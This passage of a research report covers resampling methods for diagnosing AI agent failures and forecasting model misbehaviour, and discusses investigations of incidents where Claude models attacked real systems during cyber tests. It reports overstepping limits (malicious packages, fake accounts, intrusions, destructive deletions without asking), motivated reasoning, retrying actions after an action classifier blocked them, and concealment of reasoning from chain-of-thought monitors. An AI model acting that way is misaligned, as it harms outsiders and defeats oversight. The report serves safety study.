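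Luan and colleagues also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 failed at least once. A developer who changes an agent, reruns one task and sees a different result has therefore learned very little. Even a correct answer can hide an unrepaired fault. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The agents never obtained the weather records, but on a rerun they guessed 30% from general knowledge, and the benchmark accepted the answer.

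Keeping the prefix helps investigators who want to study a failure rather than repair it. Continuing from just before the marked error reproduced the same failure in 81% of attempts, compared with 68% when the agents started over. The difference grew to about 26 percentage points when the prefix held at least nine recorded steps.

*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of a repair to revise the diagnosis of a failed run. The method picks a suspect step, continues the run with a correction written for that diagnosis, and checks whether the run now succeeds. It then uses a comparison of the two runs to decide which step was at fault. Across four benchmarks, it located errors more accurately than the other methods that used the same model as auditor, with the largest gains on structured records of tool use.

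REFLECT also has the kind of controls that DoVer lacks. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports that REFLECT tests placebo messages and corrections at the wrong step. If a placebo rescues as many runs as the real correction, the diagnosis deserves no credit. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because the real corrections ran at temperature 0 and the controls at 0.2.

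Comparing a plausible repair with plain resampling can cast doubt on whether the repair helps. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) restored 55 failed runs to their checkpoints and made this comparison for several repairs. Most of the failures involved arithmetic, but telling the agent to use its calculator did not clearly beat a simple retry at that sample size.

### What it costs

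Resampling takes many model calls. An average response in *Thought Anchors* had 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so sampling 100 continuations from every sentence would mean 14,400 continuations and roughly 30 million tokens. For an agent run of 40 steps, sampling 40 continuations from every step would take about 33,000 model calls, plus the tool calls. An investigator can avoid most of these calls by testing a few widely spaced steps first, then adding samples where the failure rate jumps. Macar and colleagues consider their method better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring, but some researchers study resampling as a live defence against models that might deliberately work against their operators.

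Continuing past the next step also requires restoring the environment faithfully. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored snapshots of 24 states in a test environment whose tools failed at random. Five copies of each snapshot always behaved identically, but they differed from the uninterrupted run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the random number sequence that determined which tool calls failed. Saving that position removed every difference.

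In this test the differences never changed the final score, but they could matter to someone studying how an agent reacts to a failed tool call. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend continuing each restored state without edits and measuring how well the continuation matches the original run. They found no such measurement reported for any of the methods they reviewed, including DoVer and REFLECT.

Finally, someone or something has to classify thousands of continuations. Shah recommends using fixed rules rather than a language model's judgement wherever possible. For the invoice agent, a program can compare two amounts. Identifying blackmail, or deciding whether two runs failed for the same reason, usually requires a model. When Luan and colleagues rechecked 72 of their judge's decisions, they confirmed 5 errors and couldn't settle 3 others.

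Errors like these hardly affect an estimate of 30%, but when the action is rare, false flags can outnumber the real cases. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in 5 of 1,000 continuations, and the classifier catches all five but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 25 continuations, 20 of them wrongly, and the harmful action will look five times as common as it is. The investigator can correct this by reading the flagged continuations. If the classifier misses harmful actions instead, the investigator would have to read a sample of the hundreds it labeled harmless.

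## What have replays shown about real incidents?

In 2026, investigators applied these methods to AI agents that had attacked real people and companies during security tests. Anthropic investigated four incidents involving its Claude models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, investigated one from its own testing, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 misused its internet access. Putting the agents back on the live internet to see whether they would repeat their actions would have been irresponsible, so both organisations resampled from transcripts of the incidents with simulated tools. They also built imitation settings in which to run models from the start.

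### Finding the incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a security test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar and found three incidents, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three occurred during capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

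In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In another, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems and stopped when it recognised that the company was real. In the third, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target.

The AI agent that Anthropic used for this first search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a stranger's machine.

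Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to security. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) to Claude for review. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

Recovering known cases is a sensible check on a search, but four cases are few. A search with a 50% chance of catching each serious incident would still catch all four about 6% of the time. By the 5% standard used earlier for clean samples, the result rules out only detection rates below about 47%. The check was also easier than a search for unknown incidents, because the people who designed it knew what these four looked like.

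The reasoning in a transcript can also mislead a model that reviews it. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through one of its existing monitors, which also relies on a Claude model. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning kept describing its surroundings as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. The large search found this incident, but it might have missed a milder one with equally persuasive reasoning. Running such a search both with and without the reasoning would be a reasonable precaution.

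### A lucky stop

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been misinformed about their surroundings, and their reasoning mostly described the real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic also found it somewhat reassuring that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own, but cautioned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

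A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two problems with the models themselves: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It did not settle how far the models had recognised that they were on the real internet, and listed resampling as one way to find out. The September assessment used resampling on all three original incidents.

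For the research model, Anthropic resampled from the point where the model recognised the real company, and let each continuation run for up to ten actions. The model backed off in only 5.5% of continuations. It never backed off when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictional one, and it always backed off when Anthropic started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. With a neutral opening, it backed off in 14% of continuations, so adding text to the model's reasoning may have had a small effect in itself.

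The model's stop in July, which had looked like good judgement, was therefore unusual. How unusual depends on what would have happened after the tenth action. If each further ten actions brought another 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If a model that ignores the evidence once tends to keep ignoring it, the attack could have gone on indefinitely. Anthropic says it doesn't know which is closer to the truth, and only longer continuations could show which.

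Another experiment suggested a practical remedy. The research model's original target had shut down partway through the exercise, making the task impossible. Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, then resampled the run from soon after the shutdown. The model gave up within four turns every time.

### Testing what a model said it believed

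Mythos 5's transcript contains nearly 1,900 actions, and the model describes the internet as a simulation throughout most of it. If that belief explains the attack, stronger evidence that the targets were real should make the model hold back.

Anthropic tested this by resampling the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package. It edited the preceding tool output to include signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details, and sampled the next five turns. The share of continuations in which the model mentioned that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%.

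When a blunter edit added one line saying that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued with the original upload, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. What the model was told about its surroundings clearly affected its behaviour, but its stated belief in a simulation explained much less than Anthropic had assumed in July. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

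Anthropic also showed each tool output from the incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the outputs likely to have come from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly identified such evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the copies had to say whether the outputs were real, while the original model ignored the question in 27% of its actions. But it called the outputs simulated in the other 72%, so those omissions probably don't explain the whole difference.

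Investigators can also cut a transcript at a chosen step and ask the model what it thinks it is doing. The answers vary with the wording of the question, so a single interview would be a poor basis for deciding what a model knew. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the question included a promise that its operators would not read the reply.

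The Opus 4.7 incident had a different cause. The model had apparently assumed that it was allowed to act against anything it could reach. It had openly described the target as a real company in its reasoning, so proof that the company was real made little difference. Resampled without edits, it acted against the company in about 69% of continuations, compared with about 67% when it saw a domain record showing an established business. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were harmless reading of pages. A forceful note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

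These results support stating plainly in prompts which systems are off limits, but a single instruction at the start of a long run may not be enough. A reminder of the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of continuations when it was the last item in the transcript, but in 40% when the model had taken three turns since the reminder.

### Would other safeguards have stopped it?

Anthropic also ran the three transcripts through safeguards that hadn't been active during the tests. One was the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, which checks each action before it runs. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. The research model's run looked more like an ordinary exercise, and the classifier had instructions not to block such exercises.

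Anthropic resampled from some of the blocked steps to see how the models would respond to a denial. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. Anthropic expects the classifier would have been broadly successful against Mythos 5, but says it didn't test enough to know how often the model would have got around it.

### Rebuilding the exercise

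When a model continues a recorded run, it can misbehave partly because the earlier part of the run already contains misbehaviour. To avoid this, Anthropic built scenarios from scratch. In the main one, a capture-the-flag task cannot be solved within its stated limits, and the model can reach a realistic but simulated internet. An automated auditor, driven by a language model, simulates the environment and tries to draw out bad behaviour.

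Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted a malicious artefact such as a booby-trapped package, deceived a person, or broke into a third party's system. Out of 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82%, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% respectively.

A gap that wide is very unlikely to be sampling error, so Mythos 5's conduct in the original incident was not a fluke. But 82% is not the chance that Mythos 5 would attack PyPI again, because the count includes several kinds of harm, some of them borrowed from AISI's incident. The scenario also combines an impossible task with an auditor looking for misbehavior. In Anthropic's July search, six of 141,006 runs led to an incident, or about one in 23,500. Those runs covered many models and tasks, most of them presumably solvable. Anthropic says it doesn't know how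 often the conditions in its scenario arise in ordinary use.

The rebuilt exercise also can't reproduce the error at the centre of the incident. In every harmful run, the model expressed a belief that something was fake. Mythos 5 took the whole environment to be fake in 76% of its harmful runs, and in the other 24% it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people for bots or actors. Believing that something was fake was a mistake on the real internet but correct in the simulation, where a model could fairly infer it from clumsy, machine-written messages sent by a supposed human. An investigator can make the simulation more convincing, but any safe version of the exercise will still be simulated, so a model that thinks it is fake will still be right.

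Clean results from a re-enactment need a check too, since a model may do nothing wrong only because the scenario is badly built. In Anthropic's simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, none of its eight production models carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks did so in 38% of runs, which shows that the scenario at least allowed the attack.

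In a third set of scenarios, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking out of its sandbox. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models in all the re-enactments, but its chart for this set shows a higher rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (70%) than for Mythos 5 (59%). Mythos 5 is still a clear outlier in the capture-the-flag scenario, which resembles the incidents most closely.

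### The institute's case

AISI learned of its incident on 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had run one security challenge 122 times with seven models, and had deliberately given them internet access. Staff reviewed all the runs using automated scanning and expert reading, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

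Nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5. That is 21% of the 43 runs with that model, a count that also appears in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The 43 runs were not independent trials. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used, so one agent's bad decision could raise the count for the runs that followed. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible within its limits.

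Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report the results of AISI's follow-up in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They cut the worst run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and had the history condensed into a summary, as the original harness did in long runs. They then added facts to the summary, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Models continued from there for up to 50 turns, while another model simulated the results of their tool calls.

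Editing a summary is a convenient way to change the information an agent has, because the new fact looks like earlier information and nobody has to forge a tool result mid-run. But the rest of the summary still described the attack plan, so the agent was working from contradictory notes.

With about four facts added, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task instead, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 facts added. Also adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped the attack in 22 of 25 samples. This largely agrees with Anthropic's finding in the PyPI case, where hints about reality changed what the model said, but only a blunt statement changed what it did.

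Järviniemi and colleagues also looked at why Mythos 5 took the maintainer for a simulation. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 such invalid arguments, all of which favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had simply been confused, it should have made some mistakes in the other direction, so this is good evidence that the need to finish the task was shaping its reasoning.

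The two investigations support each other, but less than two fully separate ones would. AISI and Anthropic shared and discussed their findings as they worked. AISI also ran its simulations in its own version of Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic developed and released. In its larger evaluation, AISI used Claude Opus 5 as the auditor. If Petri's simulated websites have a flaw that reveals they are simulated, it could affect both sets of results.

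### Why newer models did better

Järviniemi and colleagues generated 100 new scenarios for that larger evaluation and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. The table shows their results alongside those from Anthropic's September exercise.

| Model | Any severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
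| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 did worst in both columns. From Mythos 5 to Opus 5, the rate fell by a factor of less than three in Anthropic's exercise and 60 in AISI's. These factors differ partly because the groups counted different things. A fake identity is enough for the first column, while the second requires the final stage of an attack. Neither factor measures how much safer Opus 5 is in general.

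XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether the improvement came from better training or from newer models more often detecting that their behaviour is being tested.

Anthropic has some direct evidence that training can reduce biased reasoning. It continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with a broader set of exercises that teach a model to respect boundaries. In one type, the task is impossible and the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, the resulting model had a median score of 2, compared with 4 for the released Mythos 5. Because the two models share most of their history, this comparison is better evidence of the effect of training than a comparison of two different products would be. Anthropic had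 left early versions of such exercises out of the final Mythos 5, partly because it worried that they made the model lazy, and now calls that decision a mistake.

The evidence for test recognition comes from the models' reasoning. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of its conduct rather than its skill) in only 2% of runs. Newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment, but they don't claim that test recognition explains all of it. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it first sounds. Anthropic has shown that training can reduce the behaviour, and AISI has shown that how much of the observed drop came from training can't be determined from the available tests.

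The models' stated reasons for not attacking don't show whether training or test recognition explains the newer models' restraint. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mainly said that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, whereas Mythos 5, when it didn't attack, mostly cited practical obstacles such as a blocked email account. A well-trained model would give the newer models' reasons, but so would a model that had guessed what the testers wanted to see. Anthropic could separate these explanations by measuring test recognition in both of its Mythos 5 variants. If the better-behaved variant recognises tests no more often than the other, the case that training explains its behaviour becomes much stronger.

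Recognising a simulation can also skew results the other way, because a model that believes its targets are fake may attack more freely than it would in real life. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, stated in 89% of AISI's scenarios that its tool results were fabricated, and tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their re-run of the original incident for this reason. They still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, because some models say the same in real use. The PyPI incident supports this advice.

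Results also depend on whose record a model continues. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rarely or never attacked in AISI's fresh scenarios, but all three frequently did when they continued from Mythos 5's summary, which already contained a developed plan. Anthropic found similar differences when it gave its models single turns from the old transcripts. Opus 5 always held back at Mythos 5's decision point but almost never did at the research model's. An investigator with only one of those transcripts could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about Opus 5, depending on which one it was.

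The re-enactments strongly suggest that Mythos 5 has a persistent tendency to attack outsiders when a security task becomes difficult, and that the newer Claude models have less of this tendency in tests. They are weak evidence of how often any of these models would attack outsiders on the real internet.

### Outside review

Anthropic was studying its own product in both investigations. It chose which steps to resample, wrote the instructions for the models that graded the results, and decided what to publish. In its July account, it missed an incident, put most of the blame on the test setup, and credited the research model for a stop that was mostly luck. These shortcomings all favoured Anthropic. To its credit, it corrected them all in its September assessment and admitted a training mistake, but the missed incident came to light only because Anthropic was preparing files for an outsider.

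Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript from the PyPI incident, so anyone can check the company's interpretation of it. Repeating the resampling also requires access to the model, which Anthropic offers only by invitation, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

METR is in a better position. An agreement that Anthropic announced in September gives it at least eight weeks, access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and permission to hear confidential information from employees. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. METR does not appear to have published findings on either case by early December 2026.

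In August, METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack and found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Resampling from a false transcript would test a model's response to events that never happened, so outside investigators need to check the records before using them.

In November METR published a separate study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it needed to keep that evidence from other AI developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. If METR's incident review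 is published on similar terms, readers will learn its conclusions but may be unable to check the evidence.

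## Can resampling old conversations predict a new model's behaviour?

The incident investigations resampled a few runs that had already gone wrong. In a method it calls Deployment Simulation, OpenAI also resamples ordinary conversations using a model it has not yet released, to forecast how often that model will misbehave. Most safety tests before a release use prompts written or selected for their difficulty. These tests can show that a model is capable of a bad answer, but they are a poor guide to how often ordinary users will get one. Real conversations also contain fewer clues that the model is being tested.

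### From old conversations to a forecast

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes the method in five steps:

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and discards the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI isn't yet tracking.
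4. OpenAI adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the instructions for the model that grades the replies, and counts the flagged ones. Their share is the forecast.
5. After the release, OpenAI runs the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compares the rates.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 three questions and OpenAI picks the second. The new model sees the first question, GPT-5.2's answer to it and the second question, and then writes its own answer. The simulation stops there. Continuing would mean inventing the user's next message, and in early experiments extra turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

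OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It used only conversations from users who allow their data to be used this way, and removed identifying details first. It left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's use.

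For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were harmful content, such as harassment or extremism, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results. They registered their forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release, but replaced them on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. The final forecasts therefore came after the release, but nobody on the team had yet looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

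### Up or down?

OpenAI tested how well the simulation predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common, and compared it with its existing test of difficult prompts, a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, the real rate of some type of harmful content changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

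Three of the difficult prompts' six misses involved extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to the extremism prompts, so the test showed no change in either direction. Without those three cases, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts 7 out of 10. Being unable to register a change is a real weakness in a test, but the simulation's lead on the remaining cases is too small to establish much.

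For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 8 times and the difficult prompts did so 9 times, which is close to guessing. Some of these changes were so small that their direction hardly matters. But a developer doesn't know before a release which behaviours will change by at least 1.5-fold, and so can't tell which forecasts are more reliable.

### How close were the numbers?

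OpenAI reports that the forecasts had a median error of 1.5-fold across all the releases. For a behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 turns, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. Forecast and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is easy to achieve because some categories are over a hundred times as common as others, so any method that identifies the common ones will score well. Across GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same.

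The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 turns.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning contradicts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
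| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In their main test, the researchers scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the counts they later observed. The simulation beat the no-change assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). If neither method were better, the simulation would do at least this well about two times in three. The test therefore provides no evidence that the simulation predicts better than assuming no change.

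The average depends heavily on a few common behaviours. The simulation's poor forecast in the fifth row accounts for more than its entire deficit, while its good forecast in the first row offsets almost as much. With so few categories, the test could easily miss a modest advantage. An earlier version of the analysis mistakenly listed GPT-5.2's rate in the fifth row as 74, which made the no-change assumption look much worse than it was. Even with that error, the simulation's advantage was not statistically significant.

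The simulation beat the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, and in 3 of the other 9. Part of this difference is expected, because assuming no change gives a poor forecast when the change is large. The simulation is still useful because it can predict an increase, which the no-change assumption never can. For example, a developer who saw the forecast in the first row of the table before a release would know to investigate why the model had started to misreport its tools.

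### Where the errors came from

The table's last row covers a behaviour that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". The forecast rate was 21 times too low. It was also lower than GPT-5.2's rate, so it pointed to a fall, but the rate tripled.

An error like this can arise because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people's conversations have changed since the sample. To separate the two, the researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after its release. In simplified notation, the error then splits into two factors:

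*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [ *r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4) ] × [ *r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4) ]

Here *r*(5.4) is GPT-5.4's real rate, and *r*(5.4 → 5.2) is its simulated rate on prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations. In the first bracket, the model and the source of the conversations are the same, so a ratio far from 1 suggests an unfaithful environment. In the second, only the conversations differ, so the ratio measures the effect of outdated prefixes. The two factors can partly cancel. For example, if the environment cuts a forecast to a quarter of the true rate and old prefixes double it, the result is half the true rate.

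Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since changed it. This is encouraging because engineers can fix such a mismatch, but they can't collect next month's conversations in advance.

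However, the calculation requires the new model's real rate, so it can explain a bad forecast only after the release. Before the release, a developer can simulate the current model on its own conversations and compare the result with its real behaviour. This comparison exposes general faults in the environment, but not a fault that affects only the new model.

Outdated prefixes still affect the prediction. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Changes to the standing instructions may explain some of that variation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests sampling from the most recent conversations to reduce the problem.

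### Finding new misbehaviour

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misaligned behaviour the researchers knew of in ChatGPT over the period. When they later simulated the GPT-5.1 release, the automated auditor found the behaviour, so the method would have revealed the problem in advance.

For GPT-5.4, the auditor examined about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misalignment. The researchers conclude that any such behaviour occurred in at most about 1 in 35,000 turns. At that rate, the sample would contain 20 cases on average, and the chance of fewer than ten is about 0.5%. But the conclusion assumes that the auditor always recognises a new behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. The auditor's discovery of calculator hacking supports this assumption only weakly, because that behaviour was fairly common. The auditor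 could more easily miss a subtle form of deception.

### Tools that only appear to work

In a plain chat, the new model needs only text to respond to. An agent also needs responses from its tools, and the systems behind those tools may have changed since the original run. Connecting an unreleased model to those systems would also be dangerous, because it could delete real data or leak secrets during the test.

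OpenAI therefore has another language model write the tools' responses. It tested this on about 120,000 coding runs by its own employees, for which it still had the full state of the code. GPT-5.5 was the candidate and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. Each run stayed fixed up to the final turn, which GPT-5.5 then carried out itself. The simulator had four aids:

- **The original run.** If GPT-5.5 makes the same tool call as before, it can get the same result, and a similar call can get a plausible variation. The record also helps the simulator reproduce failures such as a brief loss of connection. This is important because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.
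- **The code as it was at the time.** The simulator can run commands in an isolated copy and return the real output, provided that they don't need the network or other outside systems.
- **A database of past tool calls and responses.** These come from other conversations and show what each tool's output normally looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned, but can't change anything.

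In such a simulation, the invoice agent would receive the original invoice and edit a copy of the ledger. The simulator would write the confirmation for its payment order, and no money would move.

OpenAI measured realism by showing a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the real and simulated versions of a final turn and asking which was real. The judge picked the simulated version as real 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids, and 49.5% when it had all four. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would pick it 50% of the time. Each aid helped on its own, and combining them helped more.

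A convincing tool response can still be wrong. The simulator might confirm a request that the real service would have refused, and the agent would then act on a result it could not have got in reality. OpenAI had also adjusted the simulator's instructions over eight rounds to do better against this judge, while making the judge stricter. Better evidence comes from simulating GPT-5.4 on its own past runs. OpenAI reports that the simulated rates of misbehaviour matched those in the real runs "just about, within error bars".

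This check also favours the simulator, because a model that continues its own run will often repeat tool calls whose results are in the original record. When a new model takes a very different path, the record is less useful and the simulator has to invent more of the tool results. Those runs are often the ones that matter most for a forecast.

### What happened with later models

OpenAI has since included such forecasts in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gave forecasts for ChatGPT and internal coding, but warned that the method was experimental and sometimes had significant biases. Three months later, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) said the company could not fairly check the ChatGPT forecasts because it had since changed the simulation too much.

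For the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared simulations of the new and old models, so that errors common to both simulations would largely cancel. It predicted about the same amount of harmful content in ChatGPT overall, but 40% more disallowed sexual content (from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns). It also predicted about 30% fewer false claims to have completed a task. OpenAI used a lenient 10% significance level and did not adjust for testing many categories, so about one in ten unchanged behaviours could appear to change by chance. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations, the median error was 1.2-fold for harmful content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour.

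In the coding simulation used to forecast its behaviour, GPT-5.6 Sol took severe actions more often than GPT-5.5. Severe actions are those that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of the model. In one case, a user asked the model to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive cleanup on three others without asking.

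This is the best published sign that the method works for agents, although OpenAI doesn't give the real rates alongside the forecast. The sample also included conversations with an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the result is not a clean test of whether an old model's runs can predict a new model's behaviour.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 severe flags, 53% fewer than the 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the flags are independent, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, though the true drop could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. This rate is lower than in the first experiment, but the judge this time, GPT-5.6 Sol, was more capable than the earlier one.

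The drop could also be partly due to the monitor missing more misbehaviour. OpenAI's monitor identifies misbehaviour mainly from the model's chain of thought, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information there. Comparing the forecast with real use wouldn't settle this if the same monitor was used for both. Grading a sample of runs only on the agents' actions would help, at least for severe actions such as deleting data. The card's safety and alignment chapters contain no forecast for ChatGPT and no check of the GPT-5.6 forecasts.

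### What old conversations leave out

In OpenAI's experiments, resampling could not measure behaviours that occur in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. Researchers could sample more of the conversations likely to produce such failures and then correct the estimate for the oversampling, but they would have to know which conversations those are.

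Old conversations may also fail to show what a new model can do. People tend to give a more capable model harder tasks, and they make new kinds of requests when a model gets a new tool. The GPT-5 models were fairly similar to one another, so the results may not hold after a larger jump in ability.

Even an existing model can behave very differently in situations that are rare in the sample. GPT-5.6 Sol's 73 severe flags came from 0.135% of ordinary coding tasks. On a set of extremely difficult security exercises in the same OpenAI system card, it attacked an off-limits system 55.4% of the time when its production safeguards were off. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face also grew out of such exercises. An accurate forecast from everyday coding could still miss an attack like this, so developers also need tests that deliberately put models in these situations.

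Outside researchers don't have the private conversations, so OpenAI tested a public substitute called WildChat. It contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to publication. OpenAI took 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the final reply.

The resulting forecasts had an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for forecasts based on recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, somewhat better than chance. Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Forecasts made without it had an average error of 3.1-fold for misaligned behaviour, compared with 2.5-fold for forecasts made with it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

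An independent group could therefore use WildChat to get a rough idea of which problems are common in a chatbot, but not to detect a 40% increase like the one OpenAI predicted for sexual content. To make a forecast before release, the group would also need early access to the model. WildChat's conversations came from users of OpenAI's models, so they may be less informative about other companies' products. They are also a poor starting point for forecasting how agents will behave. That would require public records of long runs with tools, and enough of the original files and services to simulate the next step.

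## Can a model tell that it is being replayed?

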